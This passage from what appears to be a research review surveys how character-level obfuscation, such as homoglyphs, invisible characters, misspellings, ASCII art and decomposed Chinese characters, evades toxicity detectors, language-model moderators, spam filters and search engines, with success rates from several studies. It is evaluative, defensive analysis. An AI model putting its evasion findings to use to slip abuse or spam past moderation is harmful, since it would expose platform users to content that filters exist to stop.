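The largest losses come from attacks where the tester could query the detector without limit. Boucher and colleagues' program could try about 350 versions of a sentence, and for the toxicity tests it could read each version's exact score. Someone who posts an insult on a website usually learns only whether it appeared, and a moderator may suspend the account after a few failed attempts.

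Hiding the scores probably helps less than limiting attempts. In an experiment on another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, Boucher and colleagues gave their program only the detector's label instead of its probabilities. At a budget of five, its success rate fell from 80.0% to 79.6%.

Li and colleagues also altered 10% of the words in each comment at random. Against three toxicity detectors they had trained themselves, this succeeded only 0.5% to 1.4% of the time, whereas a version of TextBugger with full access to the models succeeded 83% to 95% of the time. Random edits mostly change harmless words, while a person disguising an insult knows which word to change, so the random figure is not a sound estimate of how often ordinary users would succeed.

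TextBugger's most informative test for this purpose took comments edited to fool the researchers' own three models and sent them to Perspective without editing them further. Between 23% and 38% got through, depending on which model the edits had targeted. That is well below the 60% achieved by querying Perspective directly, but this method required no failed attempts on the service.

Ordinary users can also copy altered spellings that other people have found, without needing access to the detector. Hosseini and colleagues found that a spelling that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to work in another, and noted that an attacker could collect such spellings in a dictionary. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) examined messages in which real users had disguised toxic content and sorted their methods into 21 types, some of which involved layout or screenshots instead of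 single characters. People evidently do alter text to get past moderation, but the list doesn't show how often each method succeeds.

The optimised tests show that effective edits exist for a large share of comments and that a modest program can find them. Boucher and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a longer search would probably find better edits. Those results are the relevant figure for a site that faces an organised campaign, but they are closer to an upper bound for everyday comments, because most people don't search for the edits that work best.

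The share of toxic comments that users alter matters even more. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unaltered toxic comments but misses 60% of those same comments once they are altered. Recall falls only to 89% if one toxic comment in 50 is altered, but to 63% if half are. None of the five studies measured this share, because the researchers altered every toxic text in their attack samples.

### How precise are the small samples?

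Even if the test conditions matched real use, a sample of 50 sentences would leave a wide margin of error. For a measured share p in a random sample of n texts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If Perspective still caught half of the 50 sentences after an attack, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. The true recall on altered sentences from the same source could then plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The larger sample for IBM's classifier cuts the margin by more than half.

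| Share still caught | Margin with 50 sentences | Margin with 250 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±14 points | ±6 points |
| 20% or 80% | ±11 points | ±5 points |
| 10% or 90% | ±8 points | ±4 points |

Either sample is large enough to show a drop from nearly 100% to 50% clearly, but not small differences between types of change. In a sample of 50, each sentence accounts for two percentage points, so a six-point gap between homoglyphs and deletions on Perspective would be a difference of only three sentences.

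The formula doesn't work for nine phrases that all gave the same result. Even if Hosseini and colleagues had drawn their phrases at random, nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 66%, which produces nine in a row about once in 40 tries. But they chose phrases with an obvious insult from a page of examples, and those are probably easier to disguise than abuse spread over a whole paragraph.

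These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for an unrepresentative source of sentences or later changes to the model. Perspective's model has already been replaced more than once. Google apparently updated it between the 2017 and 2018 tests, and in 2022 Jigsaw described a "new generation" model, which *Critical Perspectives* (2023) reports was by then in use. Results for one version may not hold for the next. Newer detectors also lost accuracy. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested Perspective, OpenAI's moderation API and several other detectors, and their accuracy fell by 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the detector and the type of change. On text with homoglyphs, OpenAI's service was right 50.77% of the time, which the study describes as nearly random.

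## Do character-level models and large language models close the gap?

Character-level models and large language models narrow the gap for some kinds of obfuscation but not all. Perspective's character-level model lost less accuracy than subword models when researchers replaced letters. In a small English test, GPT-4o flagged nearly all the altered insults that Perspective missed. But in a 2026 test on Chinese posts, language models still lost about a quarter of their correct decisions after changes that left the posts easy for people to read.

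### How Perspective's character-level model forms its units

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a toxicity model without a fixed vocabulary. It uses Charformer, an earlier design that learns how to group bytes into units as part of the model's training. The grouping has five steps:

1. The model takes in the text as UTF-8 bytes and looks up an embedding for each one.
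2. It cuts the row of bytes into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four, and computes an embedding for each block. Beforehand it blends each byte with its neighbours, so the exact cutting points matter less.
3. A simple linear function gives every block a score.
4. Each position in the text lies in four blocks, one of each size. The model turns their scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the four embeddings in those proportions.
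5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

Suppose a comment starts with "funding". The two-byte blocks are "fu", "nd", "in" and "g" with the following space. If a Cyrillic і, which takes two bytes, replaces the Latin i, the blocks are "fu", "nd", "і" and "ng". The first four-byte block is "fund" either way, so the model still has several familiar pieces. Training can also change how much weight each block gets, whereas a standard subword tokenizer's splits are fixed before the model's training begins.

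To test the model on obfuscated text, Lees and colleagues listed readable substitutes for each English letter, such as 4 or @ for a. They then randomly replaced up to half the letters in a public set of comments and removed some vowels. Their examples are all visible changes, and they don't mention invisible characters.

The comparison used AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 50%. On unaltered comments, the new model did about as well as the existing Perspective model and two subword models. All four got worse as the share of replaced letters grew, but the new model was best at every rate from 10% to 50%. After further training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, it recovered fully, to 86.0%. The smaller version of mT5, a multilingual subword model, reached 84.5% after the same training, 2.1 points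 below its original score.

These figures don't measure how many altered comments would get past a site's threshold. The researchers altered both toxic and harmless comments, so if every score had dropped by the same amount, AUC would have stayed the same while recall at that threshold fell. The recovery came from training on the same kind of substitution used in the test, and may not extend to new kinds.

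Jigsaw deployed the model in December 2021 for ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Polish. English users kept the older model by default, with the new one available only as an experimental option. On ordinary English comments, the new model's AUC was 97.7%, slightly below the 98.2% of a BERT model with a vocabulary built from online comments. The new model's main advantage on unaltered text was in other languages.

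### What a large audit of moderation APIs left out

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to moderation APIs from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. Their audit deals with wording and the groups a text mentions. One of the three experiments altered texts, but only by replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one. None tested homoglyphs or invisible characters.

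Hartmann and colleagues address spelling only in their analysis of errors. They examined 1,086 hateful texts that an API had missed and sorted them by probable cause. Spelling variations accounted for 0% to 3% of each API's misses, compared with 19% to 28% for implicit hate, which expresses contempt without slurs or open insults. They conclude that spelling seems to give the APIs less trouble. These shares don't support that conclusion, because they also depend on how many texts in the datasets had unusual spelling. If such texts were rare, an API could miss all of them and they might still make up only 1% of its misses.

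The audit shows that a detector can miss many toxic texts even when no characters have been altered. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic texts in a dataset of mostly explicit comments, but 75% in one made up largely of implicit hate. The 75% miss rate is as bad as many of the results for deliberate obfuscation.

### Language models as moderators

In *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) compared general language models with dedicated moderation systems on 26 toxic words and short phrases. They told each language model to act as a forum moderator, answer only "True" or "False", and choose "True" in borderline cases. All the systems had recognised every phrase in its normal spelling, so the evasion rate is the share they missed after a change.

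| System | Type | Homoglyphs | Spaces inside words | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | moderation API | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | moderation API | 100% | 60% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | language model trained for moderation | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 | general language model | 88% | 32% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | general language model | 32% | 4% | 28% |
| o3-mini | general language model | 12% | 0% | 8% |
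| GPT-4o | general language model | 4% | 0% | 16% |

GPT-4o achieved its low evasion rates without flagging everything. On a mix of harmless phrases and toxic ones with homoglyphs, its F1 score was 0.98, whereas a system that always gave the same answer would have scored 0.33. Another language model, Phi-3.5, flagged every phrase, so its evasion rate for homoglyphs was 0% but its F1 score was 0.33.

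Using a language model does not guarantee robustness. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for moderation, did almost as badly on homoglyphs as the two APIs, and Llama 3.3 did only slightly better.

The homoglyph column may not cover homoglyphs in the strict sense. The paper describes them as similar-looking Unicode characters, but its example, "Y0u", replaces a letter with a digit. That kind of spelling is probably common in language models' training data, and a Cyrillic о in the same place could be harder for them. Berezin and colleagues didn't test invisible characters.

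The sample is also very small, so one miss in 26 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 20%. The gap between GPT-4o and the two APIs is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini could be. Most of the phrases are one or two words long, so the systems had no surrounding sentence for context.

### Text whose harmful meaning is visual

The same study tested ASCII art, which forms large letters out of small characters. A reader sees the word "HELLO" spread over several lines, while the software receives rows of number signs and spaces. No single character stands for the letter H, so normalisation has nothing to convert back.

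The researchers wrote the 26 phrases in 271 such lettering styles. Every system in the table above missed all 26 in the standard styles. Two other models, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, had lower miss rates, but mainly because they also flagged harmless text.

When asked to write out the hidden words, none of the language models recovered any of the phrases, and they often answered "hello" or "hello world". Six of the nine could still recognise the standard styles as ASCII art, with an F1 score of at least 0.92. A service could use that ability to send such posts to a human moderator, but it would also delay harmless drawings.

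Turning the text into a picture didn't help either. Tesseract and EasyOCR, two programs for reading text in images, picked out single symbols but never the large letters. The study didn't test whether a language model that accepts images could read the pictures.

### Chinese characters rebuilt from other parts

The most extensive test of recent language models, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), alters characters in 980 Chinese posts in two ways. Decomposition writes the parts of a character as separate Chinese characters, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces the parts with lookalikes from another script, in this case the Japanese カロ. This is close to using homoglyphs, except that a reader can see the character has been split.

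The changes were easy to undo by eye. Two annotators saw 572 altered forms without any context and named the original character in 99% of their answers. (Reading a whole post in this form may take more effort.)

The researchers tested 12 models, two each from the GPT, DeepSeek, Intern, Qwen, Gemini and Claude families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model labeled posts as hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (any other attack), benign, or context-dependent (too unclear to decide). The researchers marked the words the label depended on, such as an insult. They then altered only those words, only the rest of the post, or both, and compared each model's label for the altered post with its label for the original.

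Their main measure of agreement is conditioned accuracy, the share of correct decisions on original posts that stay correct after the change. It resembles 100% minus the evasion rate, but it also includes harmless posts and counts a switch from "hostile" to "abusive" as an error, even though many sites would remove the post either way.

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
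|---|---|---|
| Words that decide the label | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Rest of the post | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| All conditions together | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

The models lost 24% of their correct decisions, but their accuracy fell by only five points. They had chosen the reference label for only about half of the original posts, so these losses lowered accuracy by 12 points, and correct decisions on posts they had previously got wrong raised it by about 7. Some of the apparent damage is therefore models switching between labels on difficult posts. People found the posts difficult too. Before the researchers settled the labels, agreement between two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

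The second row of the table supports this reading. Altering only the background left every insult intact, but the models still lost 18% of their correct decisions. They lost 23% when only the decisive words were altered, so the loss from hiding the insult was about four points larger than the loss from making the post look odd.

For a site that removes both hostile and abusive posts, the change in missed posts matters more. The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points overall, and by 12.5 when the whole post was altered. The models also labelled more harmless or unclear posts as harmful, raising false positives by 4.7 points, whereas many of the older detectors simply let strange text through.

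### Text against image input

Ten of the 12 models accept images. An image of a post preserves the shapes a reader sees, whereas a tokenizer receives カロ as two Japanese characters with no link to 加. The table shows what share of its correct decisions each model kept when Wang and colleagues altered whole posts in a smaller, more carefully balanced set of 157.

| Model | Decomposed, as text | Decomposed, as image | Cross-script, as text | Cross-script, as image |
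|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 76.1% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 68.1% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 50.5% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
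| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 55.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 57.6% | 43.3% | 52.5% |
| Mean of the ten | 76.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 74.1% |

Images raised the mean by seven points for cross-script substitution and lowered it by six for decomposition. A likely reason is that the parts of a decomposed character are ordinary Chinese characters, which a model can connect with the original from its knowledge of written Chinese. Japanese lookalikes are recognizable mainly by their shape, which only the image shows.

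The differences between models are larger than either effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept over 90% of its correct decisions in all four columns, while Intern-S1-Pro kept between 43% and 58%. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 posts, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Warning the models that text might be obfuscated made a small difference on average. For cross-script substitution in text, it raised the mean share of correct decisions kept from 76.2% to 77.6% across the three ways of altering a post. Some models gained much more, such as GPT-5.5, which rose from 66.7% to 76.8% when the whole post was altered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62.8% to 58.1% in the same condition.

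An image should also be immune to invisible characters, since it contains only what the screen shows. Wang and colleagues didn't test them.

### Failing to read a word or misjudging it

A model can miss an altered insult because it fails to decode the word, or because it decodes the word but doesn't classify it as harmful. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these failures by asking each model to copy the visible text, write out the intended message and then choose a label. The first error was in the copy in 25% of cases, in the intended message in 12% and in the label in 33%. The remaining 30% had no error.

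The 33% includes posts that the models also misjudged in their original form, so it does not by itself show that misjudgment is the bigger problem. A fairer comparison is with the models' accuracy on the originals, which can be worked out from the published figures.

| Posts | Share of altered posts | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 50% |
| Altered, copied and recovered correctly | 63% | 48% |
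| Altered, not copied or recovered correctly | 37% | 41% |

When models recovered the message, they judged the altered post almost as accurately as the original. Most of the fall in accuracy came from posts they failed to copy or recover. This pattern held under the stricter and looser definitions of a correct copy that the researchers tried. It doesn't prove that failed recovery caused the fall, because the posts that models recovered may have been easier or less heavily altered. Some copying errors may also be harmless. For example, a model that writes 加 where the screen shows 力口 hasn't copied the text exactly, but it has recovered the intended character.

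A second Chinese study, *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), measured how often detectors passed toxic texts as safe. The texts imply abuse instead of stating it, so they are already hard to judge. The table gives the miss rates, which equal 100% minus recall, for four language models.

| Change | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
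| None | 67% | 65% | 79% | 45% | 64% |
| Characters that sound alike | 69% | 71% | 80% | 53% | 68% |
| Swapped characters | 67% | 67% | 80% | 46% | 65% |
| Traditional characters | 68% | 67% | 80% | 46% | 65% |
| Emoji | 71% | 66% | 76% | 42% | 64% |

Only the characters that sound alike had much effect, mostly on Claude and Qwen. Across all seven detectors in the study, the average miss rate was 69.5% with the changes and 68.4% without them. The 69.5% therefore almost entirely reflects how badly detectors handle implied abuse. Moderation APIs from Tencent and Baidu missed about 90% of the unaltered texts, which left little room for obfuscation to raise their miss rates.

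A detector that could decode obfuscated spellings better would catch some disguised abuse, but not the abuse it fails to recognise in plain spelling.

### Do English results carry over to other scripts?

The robustness of byte-level models on English may not carry over to Chinese. When a Cyrillic letter replaces the "i" in "fundіng", a byte-level model can still use most of the other letters. A Chinese character often carries the meaning of a whole word or a large part of one, so replacing it can remove all of that meaning. Splitting a character into its components can also mislead a model, because components such as 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth") are common words in their own right, whereas a Cyrillic letter in an English word usually just makes the word look unfamiliar.

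The tests themselves can't settle the question, because they differ in both language and type of change.

| Tested by | Language | Changes to characters or spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Lees and colleagues | English | readable substitutes for letters, missing vowels |
| Hartmann and colleagues | English | none |
| Berezin and colleagues | English | homoglyphs (possibly only digits), spaces, misspellings, ASCII art |
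| Wang and colleagues | Chinese | decomposition, cross-script lookalikes |
| Kang and colleagues | Chinese | sound-alikes, swaps, traditional characters, emoji |

None of the five studies tested invisible characters, so they provide no evidence that newer models have solved that problem. The closest comparison between English and Chinese is Berezin's homoglyphs with Wang's cross-script lookalikes. GPT-4o missed 4% of the altered English phrases, while the newer GPT-5.5 lost 33% of its correct decisions on fully altered Chinese text. But the English phrases were blunt insults with a yes-or-no answer, while the Chinese posts had four possible labels on which annotators often disagreed, so the gap could come from the script, the task or both.

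The same uncertainty applies to Perspective's character-level model. Lees and colleagues tested its resistance to obfuscation only in English, but Jigsaw first deployed it in ten other languages.

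## How much do spam filters lose in controlled tests?

A spam filter that checks only the wording of a message can lose about half its recall when a sender changes a few characters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three phone apps. The apps caught roughly 80% to 90% of spam text messages as written, but only 40% to 43% after the researchers replaced letters with homoglyphs. Hardly anyone has measured the loss for a complete email service, which also uses information about the sender and the links.

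### Email classifiers that read only the words

Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon (2020) ran an early test of homoglyphs on spam classifiers in *Visual spoofing in content-based spam detection*. They used Enron1, a public set of 1,500 spam and 3,672 legitimate emails, and trained four standard classifiers on 80% of it: a decision tree, a random forest, naive Bayes and a support vector machine. Each classifier received only a list of which dictionary words an email contained. All four scored close to 100% on the remaining emails. The researchers then replaced seven common letters with Cyrillic lookalikes in all the test emails. Accuracy, recall and F1 fell by about half, and precision fell by about 20%.

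The researchers had also altered the legitimate emails, and the classifiers flagged most of those as spam. Missed spam alone can't explain this fall, because about 71% of the emails were legitimate, and a classifier that passed every email would have been right about that often. For example, a classifier that caught all the altered spam but flagged 70% of the altered legitimate emails would be 50% accurate. Averaged over both classes, weighted by size, its recall would be 50% and its precision 82%, close to the reported results.

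Nearly every English word contains at least one of the seven letters, so the classifiers probably recognised almost no words in an altered email and labelled it spam as if it were nearly blank. When Sokolov and colleagues also put homoglyphs in the training emails, all the scores returned to nearly 100%.

A later study, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025), gives actual miss rates, though only for visible misspellings. The researchers tested six neural networks on a larger Enron set. They used one of the networks, an LSTM (which reads a text word by word), to give each word a spam score. They selected 3% of the words in the corpus by that score and altered about 30% of the letters in each. The table gives recall, calculated from the paper's raw counts because its tables label missed spam as "false positives".

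| Network | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Letters deleted | Letters inserted | Whole word removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99% | 69% | 59% | 26% | 28% |
| Fully connected | 99% | 79% | 76% | 57% | 58% |
| Convolutional | 99% | 76% | 74% | 53% | 54% |
| LSTM with attention | 99% | 79% | 75% | 58% | 60% |
| Transformer | 97% | 82% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| DistilBERT | 95% | 45% | 58% | 27% | 62% |

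The first five networks read whole words. For them, inserting letters did almost exactly as much damage as removing the word, as you'd expect if the altered word is no longer in the vocabulary. DistilBERT reads subwords, and inserting letters did far more damage than removing the word, probably because the fragments made the email look more like legitimate mail.

The LSTM lost the most among the word-based networks, probably because the researchers had used it to choose which words to alter. When they chose words by another measure, the LSTM still caught 96% of the spam with inserted letters. They altered words heavily ("localhost" became "loscahblhost") and reported no check that people could still read the emails.

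### Phone apps and altered text messages

Salman and colleagues tested three spam-filtering apps: Mezo for Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS for the iPhone. They didn't test the filter built into Google Messages. They sent the messages from a newly registered SIM card and recorded by hand whether each app flagged them. The number had no history, so a blocklist of known spammers couldn't affect the result.

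The researchers drew 300 spam messages at random from a collection of about 67,000 texts dated from 2012 to 2024. For the visible changes, they altered at most one character in each common spam keyword and left links and phone numbers alone. For the imperceptible changes, they used the program published by Boucher and colleagues, but they don't state a perturbation budget. Every message in this test was spam, so the figures measure recall.

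| Change | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Letter replaced by a similar digit or symbol | 66.2% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.7% | 63.2% | 69.7% |
| Letter inserted | 62.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Letter deleted | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Space inserted | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
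| Homoglyphs | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

Homoglyphs had an evasion rate of 46% to 54%, assuming that the apps had also caught the unaltered version of every altered message they caught. Mezo's ten-point lead on unaltered spam disappeared completely. With 300 messages, the 95% margin of error is about six points, so the last two rows don't show which app is best. (Some of the percentages, such as Mezo's 59.4%, are impossible with exactly 300 messages, so the real number may have differed.)

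The researchers had to check each result on a phone screen, so they probably chose their edits without feedback from the apps. If so, these losses are closer to what an ordinary spammer could achieve than TextBugger's results against toxicity detectors, which relied on repeated queries.

Each app also made mistakes on legitimate messages. Without any alteration, Mezo flagged 4% of them, SMS Shield 8% and VeroSMS 13%.

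The study also tests three hosted services but reports their results only for unaltered messages. SpamHunter caught 15% of the spam and OOPSpam 31%, which left little room for obfuscation to lower their detection rates. Plino caught 83% but also flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. All three are general text filters rather than SMS filters.

### Does the altered text arrive?

If a carrier or phone removes a perturbation before the message reaches the filter, the filter sees the original wording and the perturbation poses no threat. A test that passes altered text directly to a classifier skips this step and can overstate the danger.

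Salman and colleagues tested whether imperceptible changes survive delivery by sending 10 messages of each type from one Android phone to another Android phone and an iPhone. They used both ordinary SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard that runs over the internet. They report that homoglyphs and invisible characters survived on both phones and over both routes. The sending phone's messaging app corrupted the direction control used for reorderings before the message left, so the researchers excluded reorderings from their list of realistic threats.

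The researchers checked the received messages by eye, which is less convincing for invisible characters than for homoglyphs because a message looks the same whether or not a zero-width space has survived. The app results are better evidence. Invisible characters lowered recall by 33 to 47 points, which wouldn't have happened if the apps had received the original text. But this only shows that the characters survived transmission if those messages travelled over the phone network. The researchers also report app results for reorderings, which they say can't be sent intact, and don't explain how those messages reached the apps.

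Software that strips a character usually does so every time, so ten messages are probably enough to test one route. The results are less certain for other routes, because the researchers used one SIM card in one country, and they note that other carriers may normalise text differently.

### Why the same change hurts some models more

Salman and colleagues also trained seven detectors of their own. The table shows recall for five of them.

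| Model | Unaltered | Space inserted | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.0% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 76.3% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 49.7% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Convolutional network | 85.5% | 35.9% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Support vector machine | 76.8% | 12.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Adding invisible characters to spam barely lowered BERT's recall, probably because its tokenizer discards them. Replacing letters with homoglyphs cut its recall by more than half, since the tokenizer can't discard a homoglyph without losing part of the word. Three of the other models scored exactly the same on both changes, apparently because they lost the altered words entirely in each case.

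Before training these models, the researchers tested seven spam detectors that anyone can download. Recall ranged from 18% to 71% with homoglyphs. With invisible characters, it ranged from 18% for a model built on RoBERTa, whose byte-level tokenizer keeps such characters, to 91% for one built on DistilBERT. Some visible edits raised one BERT model's recall. Inserting letters, for example, raised it from 78% to 89%, so the model seems to have treated misspellings as a sign of spam.

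The starting figures for the downloaded models are unreliable. The RoBERTa model caught 99.7% of the 300 messages before they were altered, but only 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages they were drawn from. That gap is too large to be chance in a random sample, and the study doesn't explain it. The true loss for this model may therefore be smaller than the fall from 99.7% to 18% suggests.

Large language models did better in an earlier study by largely the same group. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman, Basta and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the same kinds of change and found that most, but not all, held up. But a model can also hold up by flagging messages too readily. Without examples or further training, the largest Llama 2 model caught 98% of unaltered spam but also flagged 53% of legitimate messages. GPT-4 flagged only 0.2% of legitimate messages but missed 14% of the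 spam.

### Training on altered messages and combining detectors

Training on altered messages restored most of the performance BERT had lost in the 2026 study. After Salman and colleagues added examples of every type of change to its training data, its recall on spam with homoglyphs rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. Its false positive rate on ordinary messages rose from 0.3% to 0.8%.

The 99.5% figure may be too high. The study describes the added examples as coming from the training messages in one passage and from the test messages in another. If they came from the test messages, the model could have been trained on some of the 300 messages used to evaluate it.

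Spammers may also use changes that the developer didn't anticipate. To test this, the researchers trained another version of BERT on only two types of change, inserted letters and invisible characters. It handled the visible changes it hadn't seen almost as well as the fully trained version. But with homoglyphs it caught 79.7%, about 20 points less, so training on misspellings evidently helped only partly with letters from another alphabet.

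Combining this version with two other detectors, fastText and the LSTM, raised recall on homoglyphs to 88.6% when any one of the three could flag a message. When at least two had to flag it, recall was only 48.6%, because two detectors often missed the same message.

The one-vote rule increased false positives to 2.9%, a serious drawback when spam is rare. If 500 of 10,000 messages were unaltered spam, the fully trained BERT would flag about 493 spam messages and 78 legitimate ones. The combination would flag about 497 spam messages and 279 legitimate ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. Salman and colleagues recommend stricter voting rules for traffic such as bank alerts and one-time passwords, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm.

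They did not test a simpler defence, which is to convert homoglyphs back to ordinary letters before classification.

### Why a text classifier's miss rate isn't a mail service's

A mail service can also check the sender's reputation, the links in a message, and authentication, which shows whether the message comes from the domain it names. For text messages, carriers look for suspicious routes and unusual volumes, and some phone apps look up numbers and links. Changing a letter in the wording doesn't affect any of these signals.

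Suppose the wording filter misses 60% of altered spam and the other signals miss 2%. If the two kinds of miss are independent, and the service blocks a message when either part flags it, the share of altered spam that gets through is

0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

The wording filter's 60% miss rate is fifty times the service's combined miss rate of 1.2%, but the alteration still helps the spammer. If the wording filter missed only 5% of the same spam before alteration, the combined miss rate would have been 0.1%, and the alteration would raise the number delivered from 100 to 1,200 out of 100,000 spam messages.

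It is a strong assumption that the wording filter and the other signals miss messages independently. A spammer who disguises the wording may also send from a hijacked account with a good reputation, so the same messages get past both. In that case, the second number in the multiplication should be the share of messages missed by the wording filter that the other signals also miss.

| Assumption | Wording filter misses | Other signals miss, among those | Both miss |
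|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Complete overlap, with the signals still missing 2% of all altered spam | 60% | 3.3% | 2% |
| Altered spam comes from senders with good reputations | 60% | 30% | 18% |

In the second row, the wording filter also misses every message that the other signals miss, but the total can't exceed 2%. The third row is much worse because the 2% no longer applies. This could happen if an operator measured that figure on ordinary spam, but the people who alter their text are also better at hiding the other signs. Correlation can also help the service. If its other checks flag unusual characters, for example, fewer than 1.2% of the altered messages might get through.

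Many filters add up points for each sign of spam and block a message only if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is five, and a message is blocked because it scores three points for its wording and three for its links. If the sender disguises the wording, the score drops to three and the message gets through, even though the filter still detects the suspicious links.

SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, works this way. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran version 4.0.1 on 386 real phishing emails that users in France reported in 2024. Ten ways of disguising the body of an email accounted for about 49% of the variation in the filter's scores. They suggest that the rest came from headers, link reputation and wording details that they hadn't recorded.

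Other things being equal, emails with badly formed HTML scored about two points higher, while emails with content in Base64, an encoding that turns data into plain letters and digits, scored about two points lower. Only one of the 386 emails contained homoglyphs, too few to estimate their effect. The study's "invisible text" category covers ordinary words hidden with formatting, not invisible characters.

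The only evidence in these studies on a complete commercial email filter is a single message. Sokolov and colleagues sent a Microsoft business account an email from a supposed traveller who had lost cash, a credit card and a phone in a mugging, and the filter marked it as spam. When they replaced some letters with Cyrillic ones and resent it, it reached the inbox. The substitution probably made the difference, since the researchers mention no other change. But one message sent in 2020 isn't enough to estimate a miss rate for Microsoft's filter at the time or for its current one.

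## What happens to search engines?

In 2023, Google and Bing treated most altered words as different from the originals. Pages with altered text mostly disappeared from ordinary searches, and altered queries returned different pages. The main exception was that Google seemed to ignore two invisible characters.

These findings come from *Boosting Big Brother*, in which Boucher and colleagues tested the two engines and Elasticsearch, open-source search software that organisations run on their own documents. They also tested the search chatbots that Microsoft and Google had recently launched.

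The study looked at ordinary queries that miss altered pages, altered queries that miss ordinary pages, and altered queries that match pages with the same alteration. The last case concerned the researchers most, because someone could publish misleading pages under an altered spelling of a name and spread that spelling elsewhere. People who copied it into a search engine would then see mostly those pages.

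### Disruption, hiding and surfacing

The study has a measure for each case. Disruption compares the first page of results for an ordinary query with the first page for its altered version:

disruption = 1 − (results that both queries return) / (results for the ordinary query)

Suppose a search for "garden tools" returns ten pages, and the same search with a homoglyph returns three of those ten. Disruption is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. It would be 0 if all ten came back and 1 if none did, whether the engine returned ten other pages or an empty list. The measure doesn't account for the order of the results or whether the replacement pages are worse.

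Hiding and surfacing are each scored on one altered page at a time. Hiding is 1 if the altered page is missing from the first page of results for the ordinary query, and 0 if it is there. Surfacing is 1 if the altered page appears among the first results for a query altered in the same way, and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging each score over many pages gives a percentage.

An engine that strips an invisible character from both pages and queries will find the altered page with either spelling, so a high surfacing score alone isn't a sign of weakness. The combination of scores matters, and it depends on where the engine strips the character.

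| Engine strips the character from | Ordinary query finds altered page | Altered query finds altered page | Altered query finds ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| pages and queries | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | no | yes | no |
| queries only | no | no | yes |
| pages only | yes | no | no |

The second row is the dangerous one, because only people with the altered spelling see the altered page.

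### Hiding pages from ordinary searches

The researchers needed pages whose content they controlled, so they made altered copies of Simple Wikipedia, a plain-English edition for children and language learners that had 224,219 articles at the time. They indexed the whole wiki once for each type of change, using Elasticsearch on their own computer.

To test Google and Bing, the researchers had to publish a website and wait for the engines to index it. They picked 100 articles at random and put eight versions of each online, one unaltered as a control and seven altered. Google never indexed some of the pages, even after a year. Bing indexed fewer pages than Google, so the researchers launched a second copy of the site and pooled the results. Judging by the scale of the published graph, Bing appears to have indexed roughly 70 pages of the best-covered version.

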